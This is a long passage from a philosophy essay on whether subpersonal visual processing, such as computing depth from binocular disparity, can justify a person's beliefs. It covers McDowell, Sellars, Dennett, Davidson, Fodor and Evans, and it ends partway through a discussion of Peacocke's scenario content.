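# Can Subpersonal Information-Processing Justify a Person's Beliefs? The Space of Reasons and the Realm of Law

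## Two kinds of explanation and two levels of description

Seeing, remembering and reasoning all depend on brain processes that nobody is aware of carrying out. Cognitive science describes many of these processes as computations that take in one sort of information, such as the pattern of light on the retina, and produce another, such as the distances of objects. Philosophers call such processing subpersonal because it goes on in parts of a person. John McDowell holds that it makes perception possible but justifies nothing, while his opponents hold, on several grounds, that it can help to make a person's belief reasonable. The dispute lies between epistemology and the philosophy of mind, and it has a recent counterpart in attempts to infer a neural network's reasons from its internal states.

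### A cup and a jug

Someone sits at a table and sees that a cup 1 metre away is nearer than a jug at 1.05 metres. Her eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart. To aim both of them at the cup she has to turn them inward until their lines of sight meet at an angle of about 0.065 ÷ 1 = 0.065 radians, or 3.72 degrees. For the jug the angle is 0.065 ÷ 1.05, which comes to 0.0619 radians, or 3.55 degrees. Binocular disparity, as Stroyan (2011) defines it in *Binocular Disparity (Visual Depth Perception 7)*, is the difference between two such convergence angles:

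0.065 × (1/1 − 1/1.05) ≈ 0.0031 radians ≈ 10.6 arcminutes

An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, so the difference is about a third of the apparent width of the full Moon. When she looks at the cup, the jug's image falls on places in the two retinas that do not quite correspond, and her visual system uses this mismatch to compute depth. The direction of the mismatch determines which object is nearer, but its size alone does not determine by how much, as Stroyan (2011) shows in *Binocular Disparity versus Depth (Visual Depth Perception 9)*. If the cup were 2 metres away, the same 10.6 arcminutes would put the jug 21 centimetres behind it instead of 5. The visual system therefore also needs some estimate of distance, which it can get partly from the inward turn of the eyes. The woman at the table does no trigonometry herself and knows nothing about this process.

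We can explain her belief that the cup is nearer by the computation just described, or by the fact that she can see that it is nearer. Both explanations may be true. But she could give the second herself, and if a friend objects that the light is bad, she can defend it or back down. It also counts in favour of her belief, since nobody sees that a cup is nearer unless it is nearer. The computation appears to have neither feature. It would run in the same way if she were looking into a stereoscope, which presents a separate flat picture to each eye. There would then be disparity and an impression of depth, but no cup. Charles Wheatstone invented the stereoscope in the nineteenth century and used it, according to Lancaster University's *Binocular disparity*, to show that the brain estimates relative depth from horizontal disparity.

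### The space of reasons and the realm of law

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars supplied the usual name for what the second answer has and the first seems to lack. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims or are able to, rather than describing it as an empirical science would.

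Sellars came to this through an example in which Jones looks at something green and says "This is green". His report has authority partly because, in normal conditions, people like Jones reliably say this when something green is in front of them. Sellars thought this reliability was necessary but far from sufficient, because Jones must also know that his utterances are reliable signs of green things. A rangefinder that printed "cup nearer" whenever the cup was nearer would be reliable, but by this standard it would know nothing. It follows that nobody can know one fact by observation without knowing many others, including general facts about what is a sign of what.

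That looks like a regress, because Jones presumably learned the general facts from earlier observations, which would themselves have required general knowledge. Sellars replies that Jones must now remember the earlier particular facts, but need not have known them as facts at the time. A child can pick up the habit of saying "green" at the right moments long before saying it expresses knowledge. The reply stops the regress, but Sellars's standard still implies that infants and animals have no observational knowledge, and much of the later dispute is about whether to accept that result.

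Sellars also claimed, more generally, that no one can fully analyse epistemic facts, meaning facts about knowledge and its justification, into facts of other kinds. He compared the attempt to the naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining what is good in terms of what is natural. He made this claim early in the essay and defended it later, partly in the passage on Jones. A philosopher who thinks reliability is enough for Jones to know will therefore find the general claim less compelling.

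McDowell introduced the term "realm of law" for the other side of the contrast in *Mind and World* (1994). The realm of law includes whatever we understand by subsuming it under natural laws. Optics relates the distance of the jug to the disparity between two images, and physiology relates that disparity to the firing of cells. Someone who grasps these regularities understands why the signal came out as it did. Explanation in the space of reasons instead makes a belief or an act intelligible by showing that it is, or comes close to being, what it "rationally" ought to be (McDowell's word, quoted in Zoe Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*). Some writers speak of a "space of causes" instead of a realm of law, but McDowell avoids that phrase because he does not want to deny that reasons can be causes. For example, the woman may well believe that the cup is nearer because she sees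 that it is, where "because" is causal.

Richard Rorty used the contrast to criticize a whole philosophical tradition. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he accused John Locke, the seventeenth-century founder of British empiricism, of confusing an explanation of how we come to have beliefs with a justification of them. Locke traced ideas back to the impressions that objects make on the mind, and believed he was finding out what we can know and how certainly. Rorty asked why a causal history should show anything about that. He thought Locke had treated knowledge as a relation between a person and an object, similar to physical contact, when he should have treated it as a relation between a person and a proposition, which requires reasons rather than an object's effect on the mind.

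This charge is historically questionable. Locke says at the start of his *Essay* that he will not go into the physical workings of the mind, so he was at least aware of a difference between the two inquiries. The charge also has philosophical force only against someone who moves from cause to justification without noticing the step. It does not show that the step can never be taken. Someone who holds that the right sort of causal history makes a belief justified takes the step deliberately, so answering them requires a separate argument.

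### The terms of the dispute

Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. Some writers use the word only for reasons that the thinker can grasp. Starting from that narrower sense would settle much of the dispute by definition, so the wider sense is safer.

A person can have a good reason for a belief and hold the belief for a bad one. Suppose the woman measured the table this morning and wrote down where the cup and the jug stand, but now believes that the cup is nearer only because it is blue and she thinks blue things are always nearer. Her measurements support the belief, but she does not base it on them. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which the thinker holds it. Most epistemologists count a belief as well held only if the thinker bases it on good reasons, rather than merely having them.

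Information that removes or weakens a belief's justification is called a defeater, and two kinds are common. If a friend runs a tape measure along the table and finds the jug at 95 centimetres, the woman has what epistemologists call a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that her belief is false. If the friend tells her instead that she is looking into a stereoscope, she has an undercutting defeater. She has learned nothing about where any cup or jug stands, but her visual impression is no longer a good reason to believe anything about it. The undercutting case matters here because what she learns is a fact about the cause of her experience. Rorty's complaint against Locke therefore has to allow that a fact about causes can enter the space of reasons once the thinker knows it. It is much harder to say whether such a fact can justify anything while she doesn't know it.

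The word "reason" has several senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an act. A motivating reason is what the person took to count in its favour, and an explanatory reason is whatever explains why the belief or act came about. One fact can be all three at once, as when a woman reaches for a cup rather than a jug because she sees that the cup is nearer. If she is instead looking at a stereoscopic picture without knowing it, she still reaches. There is no nearer cup, so she no longer has that normative reason. Her motivating reason is unchanged, since she still takes the cup to be nearer. Her reaching is partly explained by a small difference, unknown to her, between two flat images. The computation of depth is clearly an explanatory reason for her belief and not her motivating reason. Philosophers disagree about whether it affects how good the belief is.

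Internalists about justification say that whether a belief is justified depends only on what lies within the thinker's perspective. Externalists say that other things can matter too, such as how often the process behind the belief yields truth. The labels can mislead, because the computation of disparity happens inside the thinker's skull but counts as external for internalists who ask what she can find out by reflection. Other internalists ask only whether something is among her mental states. For them, the status of the computation depends on whether a state of her visual system counts as one of her mental states, which is a question about levels of description.

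### Dennett's distinction

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". His example was pain. We can say that someone is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that the pain made her react as she did. *Personal and sub-personal* (Hornsby, 2000) reports him as holding that the vocabulary of persons allows us to say nothing more. Any further explanation has to describe nerves and brains, and Dennett thought that when we describe those, we are no longer talking about the person's pain.

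Dennett credited the thought to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, both of whom held that some explanations stop sooner than philosophers expect. It also applies to the woman at the table, who can tell that the cup is nearer just by looking. She does nothing further to tell this, such as measuring or inferring, although her visual system does a great deal.

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, illustrates two kinds of explanation with a broken window. We can explain why the window broke by saying that somebody threw a stone. This explanation is horizontal because it accounts for an event by earlier events. We can explain why glass shatters in that pattern by its molecular structure. This explanation is vertical because it accounts for a feature of a thing by its components. Everyday psychology is mostly horizontal, since it explains what people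 do by what they previously believed and wanted. Vertical explanation had long seemed impossible in psychology, because describing the components as cells and chemicals seems to change the subject, while describing them in psychological words seems to produce nonsense.

Psychologists had begun to do the second of these anyway. In the early 1960s, J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave explained a capacity of the whole person by dividing it into simpler capacities and assigning each to a subsystem. In depth perception, for example, one subsystem might pair up features in the two eyes' images, another measure the offset within each pair, and a third combine the offset with an estimate of distance. Scientists now routinely attribute cognitive capacities to parts of a person, and one of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's stock examples is the claim that the early visual system judges depth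 from retinal disparity. Dennett wanted to defend this practice but faced two objections.

According to the mereological objection (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes), "judges" is a word for whole people or animals, and applying it to a piece of brain is the same kind of mistake as calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is. Wittgenstein had said that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind. Dennett took up the qualification about behaving like a human being. In 2007 he wrote that the behavior of brain parts turns out to be enough like guessing and deciding "to warrant stretching ordinary usage to cover it". He presented this as a surprising empirical discovery.

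This seems an adequate defence of cognitive science, since the extended uses of these words have proved useful in explanations, but it settles less about justification. When a person judges that the cup is nearer, we can ask whether she ought to have, and blame her if she was careless. Dennett does not show in his reply that this kind of appraisal still applies when the word "judges" is extended to a visual system. Perhaps the system's judgments cannot be good or bad by the standards of reason, or perhaps they are more like a person's. To find out, we would have to examine the particular processes and what rational appraisal requires.

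According to the homunculus objection, even if psychological words can be applied to parts of a person, using them to explain her abilities leads to a regress. If she sees depth because a little observer inside her sees depth, then that observer needs another inside it, and so on. Dennett, following Attneave, replies that the regress arises only if the inner agent has the very capacity being explained. It can be avoided by explaining the capacity through a team of agents, each stupider than the whole. Their jobs can be split among still stupider agents until the remaining agents are so simple that a mechanism can do their jobs and psychological words are no longer needed. Dennett gives the example of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She breaks the task into recognising questions, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant readings, and keeps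 dividing until the pieces are obviously mechanical. This reply fully answers the objection if the division can be carried through, and there is no special reason to doubt that it can for stereoscopic depth.

### Two versions of the distinction

McDowell, Jennifer Hornsby and others influenced by Sellars adopted Dennett's terms but identified the personal level with the space of reasons and the subpersonal level with the realm of law. Drayson calls these philosophers the Pittsburgh school, after the university where Sellars and McDowell taught, and finds four differences between their distinction and Dennett's.

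The most basic difference concerns the kind of explanation used at each level. Dennett's point was that scientists can attribute psychological capacities to the parts of a person to explain them, much as the rest of us do to explain the person. For the Pittsburgh philosophers, the two levels have different kinds of explanation: explanations of the person are subject to norms of rationality, while explanations of the parts appeal to laws.

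The second difference is between wholes and their parts. Dennett takes the personal/subpersonal distinction to be just this difference, but Hornsby thinks it is only half of the distinction. One level of explanation covers the pressure and temperature of a gas and another covers the motions of its molecules, but both are impersonal, because neither appeals to what the gas has reason to do. The kinetic theory also explains what the gas laws explain, whereas Hornsby denies that any account of brain events will explain a person's acting for a reason in the same way.

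Third, Drayson says that the Pittsburgh philosophers restrict the personal level to explanations that give reasons by citing beliefs and desires, whereas Dennett's first example was pain. This fairly describes the school's emphasis but is too strong for Hornsby, who keeps pain at the personal level alongside reasons and explicitly says that not every explanation at that level has to give reasons.

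The last difference is whether subpersonal explanation is psychological. Dennett coined "subpersonal" for a type of psychological explanation. On the Pittsburgh view, as Drayson describes it, mental terms apply correctly only to persons, so an explanation in terms of a person's parts is ultimately physiological.

Which side can better claim Dennett's support is less clear than a list of differences suggests. Hornsby argues that the Dennett of 1969 was on her side and later abandoned his distinction. Drayson concedes that the early book leans towards the view that mental words do not refer to anything and that personal-level explanation is not causal, and that this drew the Pittsburgh philosophers to it. Her stronger point, which does not depend on how Dennett is read, is that a distinction between explaining wholes and explaining parts does not imply that only wholes belong in the space of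 reasons. Anyone who wants that conclusion has to argue for it, as McDowell does.

The word "subpersonal" is also ambiguous. Many writers use it only for states whose information the thinker cannot draw on in reasoning, which Stephen Stich had called subdoxastic. Others use it for any state described by a theory of a person's parts, and some of those states may correspond to ordinary beliefs. Drayson points out that José Bermúdez switches between the two uses in consecutive sentences. Bermúdez calls Jerry Fodor's computational theory of thought a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious self-criticism, and infers that Fodor cannot account for self-criticism. Each premise is true on one reading of "subpersonal", but no single reading makes both true.

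The meaning of "person" also varies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts philosophers who use the word for a rational, reflective agent, responsible for her actions, with cognitive scientists who use it for any individual cognitive system, including a rat or an artificial intelligence.

From here on, "personal level" means description of the whole person or agent, who perceives, believes and acts, and "subpersonal level" means description of the parts and processes inside an agent, such as the computation of depth from 10.6 arcminutes of disparity. This is close to Dennett's sense. It also fits the proposal in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (Dänzer 2023) that the distinction applies primarily to descriptive statements, and to explanations only because they are made of such statements. These definitions do not place the personal level in the space of reasons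 or exclude the subpersonal level from it. On the Pittsburgh definitions, the woman's visual system could not, by definition, contribute to the justification of her belief.

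## McDowell: processing makes experience possible but justifies nothing

McDowell made his case in two works of 1994. *Mind and World* is about what can justify a belief at all. The essay "The Content of Perceptual Experience", which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*, is about what goes on inside a perceiver. He does not number his steps, but the two works together amount to this argument:

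1. Whatever justifies a belief bears a rational relation to it, such as implying it or making it probable. Merely causing the belief is not enough.
2. Only something with conceptual content can bear a rational relation to a belief.
3. The states of a subpersonal system, such as the one that computes depth, have no content of their own. Scientists describe them as if they had.
4. Perceiving does not consist in having access to what such a system produces.
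5. So subpersonal processing justifies nothing that a person believes, either directly or by passing its content on to her experience.

The content of a state is what it represents as being so, for example that the cup is nearer. That content is conceptual if representing it requires concepts that the thinker could also use in a judgement.

### Excuses and reasons

Suppose that the woman's belief about the cup ultimately rests on raw sensory input, to which she has applied no concepts. Sellars attacked the idea that such input could be a foundation for knowledge, and called it the Myth of the Given. McDowell objects that the Given offers "exculpations where we wanted justifications". If a driver brakes late because a wasp has stung her, the sting excuses her but does not show that she braked at the right time. Similarly, if raw input simply causes the woman to believe that the cup is nearer,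 she cannot help believing it, but nothing yet counts in favour of what she believes.

Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this with what he calls the Enclosure Model. The space of reasons, where everything has conceptual content, is a region inside the larger realm of law. Only things with content can imply a claim or make it probable, so whatever lies outside the space of reasons can cause beliefs but cannot justify them.

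An example in Pietroski's *Critical Notice* of the book (1996) supports the first premise. Holmes and Watson look at the same scene, and only Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim. If we say only that the environment controls their thoughts in different ways, we leave out that Holmes had reasons, and that Watson changed his mind once he saw those reasons.

The example shows that some justification works like this, but not that all of it does. In his 1995 review of *Mind and World* for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor suggests that exculpation may sometimes be justification. Suppose someone cannot help believing that there is a tree in front of her, there is one, and psychologists can explain why such beliefs are reliably true for people in her situation. Fodor asks why that is not good enough. He notes that when McDowell considers this option, he changes his complaint, allowing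 that the causal story may provide a justification but objecting that it need not provide the subject's own reasons. Fodor thinks this objection amounts to little, since her reason for believing that there is a tree is that she sees it.

That reply helps McDowell more than Fodor, because "She sees it" is the sort of reason McDowell has in mind and doesn't mention any processing. But justification in the wide sense may include more than the thinker's own reasons. If it does, the contrast between excuses and reasons is not enough to establish premise 1. Reliabilists think what matters is that the computation of depth generally makes people right about cups, whereas wasp stings do not generally make drivers brake at the right moment.

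### Davidson's alternative

The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that raw input cannot justify anything, and concluded that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. On his coherence theory, experiences cause beliefs, but a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. McDowell thinks this leaves thought "spinning in a void", because the world would have no rational bearing on it. He compares philosophers to people on a seesaw, who turn to coherence when they see that the Given fails, then return to the Given when they see that coherence cuts thought off from the world.

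Wright finds the image of spinning unfair, because beliefs are under a good deal of constraint even for a coherentist. Nobody chooses which beliefs the light on her retinas will produce, and a coherentist can add that she then has to make those beliefs fit with everything else she believes. Davidson answered the sceptic, who worries that a coherent set of beliefs might still be false, by arguing that we cannot interpret anyone as having beliefs without taking most of them to be true. McDowell objects that this answer "starts too late". His worry is that if experience only caused our beliefs, they would not be about the world in the first place.

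Pietroski considers a brain in a vat that has only ever received electronic signals. Davidson would say that most of its beliefs are true and are about its electronic surroundings. This does not reassure McDowell, because it makes us less sure what we believe without making us more sure that we are in touch with the world. Pietroski replies on Davidson's behalf that truth is already a relation between representations and the world. It is hard to see how someone could accept that most of our beliefs are true and still worry that they are out of touch with reality.

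The weak point is the step from "experience merely causes beliefs" to "beliefs have no empirical content". Wright calls this step crucial and complains that McDowell doesn't develop it properly. The idea seems to be that a judgement gets its content from its rational relations to other things with content, and that merely being caused by something does nothing to determine what a belief is about. Wright finds this basic idea plausible enough but dogmatic as it stands, because McDowell brushes aside the philosophers who have tried to explain content in natural terms. It also needs qualifying to fit McDowell's own view that a thinker's surroundings help determine what she is thinking.

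In a 1999 lecture in *Reason and Nature*, McDowell (2000) put the choice more modestly. Two thoughts together make it look impossible for us to think about the world. One is that our thinking must answer to the impressions the world makes on us. The other is that impressions are natural events, and so not the kind of thing that thinking could answer to. Davidson rejects the first and McDowell the second. McDowell prefers his own choice because he can explain why the thought he rejects was tempting, while Davidson merely tells us to stop thinking the other one. That is an advantage if the aim is to cure a confusion, but it doesn't show that Davidson is wrong.

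McDowell and Davidson disagree about whether experience can justify beliefs, but they agree that subpersonal processing cannot. For Davidson, a computation of depth justifies nothing because it is not a belief. McDowell therefore has to refute Davidson to defend his view of experience, but his claim about processing does not depend on doing so.

### Concepts at work in seeing

McDowell gets off the seesaw by holding that experience already has conceptual content. In seeing, the woman at the table involuntarily draws on her abilities to think of cups and of one thing as nearer than another. She does not first receive raw input and then apply concepts to it.

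He explains this with an idea from Peter Geach, who had modelled judgements on sentences. The words of "the cup is nearer" are combined grammatically, and the conceptual abilities someone exercises in judging that the cup is nearer are combined in a similar way. McDowell then models experiences on judgements. When the woman sees that the cup is nearer, she passively draws on the same abilities, in the same combination, that she would actively exercise in judging that it is. So treating the experience as a reason is no more difficult than treating the judgement as one.

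The passivity of experience distinguishes it from belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. She cannot change how they look, but she can refuse to believe that they are unequal. An experience therefore has the sort of content a belief has without being a belief, a possibility McDowell thinks Davidson missed.

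Wright points out that the view so far could still be coherentism with experiences added to the stock of beliefs, because the world might only cause the experiences. McDowell therefore adds that when all goes well, the woman takes in the fact that the cup is nearer, and this fact is a reason for her belief. It follows that she would have a worse warrant if a stereoscope merely made the cup look nearer, as epistemological disjunctivists hold and Tyler Burge denies.

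McDowell (2013) says in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)* that he no longer takes perceptions to be propositional, which means having the form of a claim that something is so. He still counts them as reasons, and regards that as the fundamental point. But he can no longer use the simplest argument for premise 2, which was that only something in the form of a claim can imply another claim or make it probable. If an experience can be a reason without having that form, the demand for concepts needs another argument. Gareth Evans, Christopher Peacocke and Richard Heck reject the demand and hold that experience can give reasons without concepts.

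### Dennett's presentiments

The content of the woman's experience could still simply be content that her visual system has computed and passed on. If so, the processing might help to justify her belief. Dennett proposed roughly this kind of theory in "Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness" (1978), and McDowell attacks it in his essay.

In Dennett's model, perceptual subsystems turn bare data into richer information and put results from several stages of processing into a short-term memory, which feeds a subsystem that controls speech. Miguens (2010), in *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção*, distinguishes three kinds of access in the model. In the first, one subsystem can draw on the results of another. In the second, the speech subsystem can draw on whatever is ready for report. The person is not the subject of either. The third kind, personal access or awareness,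 is supposed to arise from the first two, since a person is aware of the content that has become available for her to report.

McDowell agrees with Dennett that we have no such access to the structure of our inner states. People see a table with things on it, not the two flat arrays of light that the visual system starts from. But he rejects Dennett's account of what seeing is like. Someone who is writing may suddenly feel, without knowing why, that a person is looking over her shoulder. Dennett calls this a presentiment and thinks ordinary vision supplies many of them. On this account, it simply occurs to Dennett that there are pages in front of him, and his visual system is the obvious source of the thought.

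This seems wrong about vision, and McDowell argues that it matters because when someone looks at a cat and thinks "That cat is asleep", her thought is about that particular cat. She could learn from a presentiment at most that a cat of a certain description, in a certain place, is asleep. Some other cat might fit the description, however long it is. She could add the hypothesis that a real cat caused the presentiment, but people do not rely on a hypothesis to think about a cat in front of them.

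Dennett also inherits an older problem from David Hume, although he wasn't thinking about epistemology. Hume thought of experiences as impressions that were not themselves encounters with objects, and he found no rational way to get from them to knowledge of objects. Dennett's presentiments are not encounters with objects either. McDowell takes Immanuel Kant to have accepted Hume's result and concluded that experiences must be encounters with objects from the start.

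The visual system could not make up the shortfall by attaching to every output a note that the fact reported had caused the report. In normal surroundings the note would usually be true. But a visual system can't distinguish inputs that have different kinds of cause, so it would attach the same note if the woman were looking into a stereoscope. McDowell compares the note to an expression of blind faith.

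### What the frog's eye tells

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published the paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". Dennett liked Michael Arbib's suggestion that we would do better to speak of what the eye tells the frog. McDowell defends the original title. "Telling" is a metaphor for passing information between parts of an animal, here from the eye to whatever controls the frog's movements. If we want to say that the frog itself gets the message, we need to explain how.

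Dennett explains human perception as access to some of the content inside us. McDowell answers that if perceiving were this kind of access, the explanation should be equally plausible for frogs. He says it seems absurd to claim that a frog sees by something like introspection, because perception gives the frog access to its pond, not to content inside it.

Dennett could answer that access to content need not be access to an interior. Someone who reads about a flood in a newspaper learns about the flood, not about newsprint. But she can learn from the newspaper because its writers understood what they were writing. On McDowell's view, nothing inside the frog understands anything, so there is no message for the frog to read. His rejection of the access theory (premise 4) therefore depends heavily on his claim that subpersonal states have no real content (premise 3).

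McDowell accepts that a discovery about processing can correct a claim about what an animal perceives. Anyone who watches frogs catch flies will suppose that they see bugs, but a frog's visual equipment does very little processing and reacts to any small moving speck. So we should say that the frog becomes informed, at best, of something bug-like at a certain place, which is good enough in its normal surroundings. He thinks the account of the frog's inner workings and the account of what it sees can correct each other, but the first never becomes the second. By the same reasoning, research on binocular disparity could correct our view of what the woman at the table sees, and so of what reasons her seeing gives her.

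### Syntactic engines

McDowell takes the phrase "syntactic engine" from Dennett. A syntactic engine's operations depend on the structure of its states, not on what those states mean. A pocket calculator that displays 56 when someone enters 7 × 8 would do the same if the numerals named towns. According to McDowell, the visual system works this way too. Its receptors convert light into signals, and from then on the structure of the signals determines what happens. The system is not informed about cups, or even about the light. An animal, by contrast, is a "semantic engine" because it becomes informed of things around it and lives among them more or less competently.

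So when scientists ascribe content to states of the visual system, they speak as if it were a semantic engine. McDowell insists that this does not discredit the ascriptions. Physiology constrains which contents scientists can ascribe, as the frog's eye shows. The ascriptions also help explain how a frog catches flies. It could not do so if it were full of uniform jelly, and nobody knows how to connect its inner machinery with this competence except by describing the machinery as if it interpreted signs.

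The ascriptions explain how an animal is able to perceive. McDowell calls this an enabling explanation and contrasts it with a constitutive explanation of what perceiving is. An account of the lungs and vocal cords explains how people are able to sing, but not what it is to sing in tune. He keeps the two kinds of explanation apart because an animal's real dealings with content would start to look unreal if they consisted in nothing more than "as if" content. He thinks this has happened in Dennett's work. Dennett wrote that the syntactic skill of our brains "permits us to be interpreted" as semantic engines, whereas McDowell would say that it enables us to be semantic engines.

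McDowell's position is consistent with cognitive science. He allows that Dennett's model of consciousness may well be right as an account of what makes consciousness possible. He reconciles two theorists of vision in the same way. James Gibson held that perceiving is not processing information but simply picking it up. David Marr, whose computational theory McDowell calls brilliant, thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard the processing is. According to McDowell, Gibson described what an animal does and Marr described the machinery that makes this possible, so their accounts are compatible.

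Premise 3 can be questioned. If only structure determines what a system does next, meaning plays no part in driving it, but its states could still have meaning. A frog's cells also work by structure alone, yet McDowell counts the frog as a semantic engine because of the way it lives in its environment. Someone could argue that a state of the frog's visual system has content for a related reason, because of the job it does in the frog's life. McDowell could answer that this would be content for the frog and not for its visual system. But the woman at the table is not informed of a disparity of 10.6 arcminutes, although her visual system does seem to register it. McDowell has to say that this registering is representation only in an "as if" sense, and the syntactic engine argument alone does not prove that.

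In his 2013 paper, McDowell softens his 1994 claim that talk of content at the subpersonal level is irreducibly metaphorical, which he later thought "unduly provocative". Burge had described the visual system as computing the ratios between light intensities along edges, and McDowell accepts this as a perfectly proper use of the word. In the primary sense, he says, computing is something human beings learn to do and can do only with understanding. Visual systems compute in an extended sense, as do the machines we call computers. Scientists arrive at the extended sense by modelling one activity on another, keeping part of the original meaning and dropping the rest.

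This is more accurate than calling it all metaphor, but it leaves open whether the standards of good and bad reasoning apply to a visual system, a question that Dennett's stretched use of "judges" also raised. McDowell's position requires that they don't, while philosophers who think unconscious inferences can be rational or irrational believe they do.

McDowell could lose the argument over premise 3 and still keep his conclusion. Pietroski notes that McDowell lets scientific psychologists ascribe nonconceptual content to the states that cause experience, provided that nobody takes those states to justify anything. The frog, for example, really is informed about the speck, but it has no concepts and so, by McDowell's standards, no reasons. To show that processing can justify beliefs, an opponent must either deny that justification is a rational relation or show both that the processing has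 real content and that this kind of content can justify beliefs.

### One fact in two places

*Locating the Space of Reasons* (Church 2006) objects to the sharp line between the space of reasons and the realm of law. When someone sees that a flame is growing, the fact that it is growing gives her a reason for belief, and on McDowell's account that fact belongs in the space of reasons. But natural laws also connect the flame's growth to heat and oxygen. It would be hard to learn such laws by looking at flames unless the facts we see were the facts the laws describe.

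Church concludes that a single fact can be what it is because of both lawful and rational relations. She compares such a fact to a blush. A reddening of the face is a blush only if it involves blood flowing to the skin and is related to what the person thinks about how others see her. There is no sensible way to divide a blush into a lawful part and a rational part.

McDowell can accept a good deal of this. In his lecture he contrasts two ways of making things intelligible, rather than two collections of things, and he says that an impression is both a natural event and something that belongs in the space of reasons. But if he agrees about the flame, he can't conclude that processing justifies nothing from the fact that it belongs to the realm of law, since the growing flame belongs there too and does justify a belief. The relevant difference must be that the woman sees the flame grow but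 is not aware of her visual system's computations. Philosophers disagree about whether justification requires this kind of awareness, so that requirement needs its own argument.

### Second nature

McDowell argues that a natural event such as an impression can belong in the space of reasons because nature includes more than what the natural sciences describe. He borrows from Aristotle the notion of a second nature, meaning the abilities and habits that a person acquires through upbringing. In learning a language, children learn what counts as a reason for what. Responding to reasons is then part of their nature, even though no law of physics or physiology describes it as such. McDowell wants this account to avoid two views. Bald naturalism finds a place for reasons in nature only by redescribing them in the terms of natural science. Rampant platonism places them outside nature and leaves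 it a mystery how human beings could respond to them.

In his review, Fodor complains that McDowell calls second nature natural without explaining how it could be. McDowell's talk of minds "resonating" to reasons is a metaphor, and Fodor thinks nothing can literally resonate to what is outside the natural order. He also asks how anything outside the realm of law could make anything happen.

Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, answers on McDowell's behalf that critics expect the wrong thing from the notion, which is mainly defensive. To show that reason is not alien to human beings, McDowell needs only one plausible story about how they come to have it, and children's learning to talk provides one. Many good questions remain for scientists, such as how the capacity for language evolved, in what order children acquire certain concepts, and how far extra training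 can make up for a deficit. Someone who demands that a philosopher build rationality out of materials governed by natural laws assumes the project McDowell rejects.

This deals with the accusation that McDowell believes in something supernatural, but leaves Fodor's question of how second nature works. McDowell can leave that question to scientists, since his own distinction lets him welcome an enabling explanation of how a brain that learns language comes to respond to reasons. He would deny only that this explains what responding to reasons is. Fodor expects a complete psychology to explain that too, but Wright gives a reason to doubt that it can. Even if scientists could identify a person's beliefs and desires with the brain states that cause her behaviour, they would still have to explain why those beliefs and desires make the behaviour reasonable. Fodor is confident that science can do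 this, but he has not yet explained how.

The emphasis on language raises a problem that has little to do with metaphysics. McDowell does not deny that a dog sees objects, but he reserves "experience", in the sense that can give a subject reasons, for creatures that can make judgements. Tumulty points out that some people with severe cognitive impairments reach adulthood without acquiring a language, and she argues that McDowell's account does not allow him to include them on the grounds that they share in human social life.

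## Evans, Peacocke and Heck: experience can give reasons without concepts

McDowell's argument depends on the premise that only something with conceptual content can bear a rational relation to a belief. Evans's earlier account of perception in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) conflicts with this premise. He held that the senses give us information with nonconceptual content, which someone can take in without having the concepts we would use to describe it, and that we base our judgements on this information. Peacocke and Heck later defended nonconceptual content against McDowell. They agree with him that experiences give us reasons for our beliefs and do not merely cause them, but they deny that experiences need conceptual content to do so.

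### Evans's informational system

Evans grouped perception, memory and testimony together as an informational system. Its states are not beliefs, which is why the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson set out his main example, hearing where a sound comes from. An animal's auditory states have spatial content for the animal only if they both vary with the direction of the sound and guide what the animal does. For example, a rat can swim towards the place where it hears a sound without having a concept of left or right.

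Evans counted an informational state as an experience only if it feeds into a "thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system" and can thereby affect what the subject thinks and plans. Only then does the person, rather than some part of her brain, receive the information. He added this condition because of blindsight, which usually follows damage to the visual cortex. People with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when an experimenter makes them guess what is there.

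Evans's account resembles Dennett's model, with thought in place of speech, so it may seem open to McDowell's complaint that perception gives a frog access to its pond, not to its own interior. Evans's answer is that someone who wants to check how things look to her looks at the world again rather than inspecting the state that her looking produces.

Bermúdez and Macpherson think Evans got the explanation of blindsight backwards. He says the information isn't conscious because it fails to guide deliberate thought, but they find it more natural to say that it fails to guide thought because it isn't conscious. Since people with blindsight have concepts, their case also cannot show that creatures without concepts have no experiences. If this is right, a link to a reasoning system is an effect of consciousness, and consciousness has to explain why a perceiver has a reason and a blindsighted guesser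 apparently does not.

### A square and a diamond

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke tried to say exactly what nonconceptual content is by introducing scenario content. We can treat the woman at the table as the origin, with axes running forwards, sideways and up. We could then specify a way of filling the space around her by stating, for every point, whether there is a surface there, how it slopes and what colour it is. Many slightly different ways fit what she sees, because her vision is not perfectly precise, and together they make up the scenario content of her experience. The experience is correct if her actual surroundings match one of them. In all of them a cup-shaped surface is nearer to her than a jug-shaped one, but she needs no concept of a cup or of distance to have the experience.

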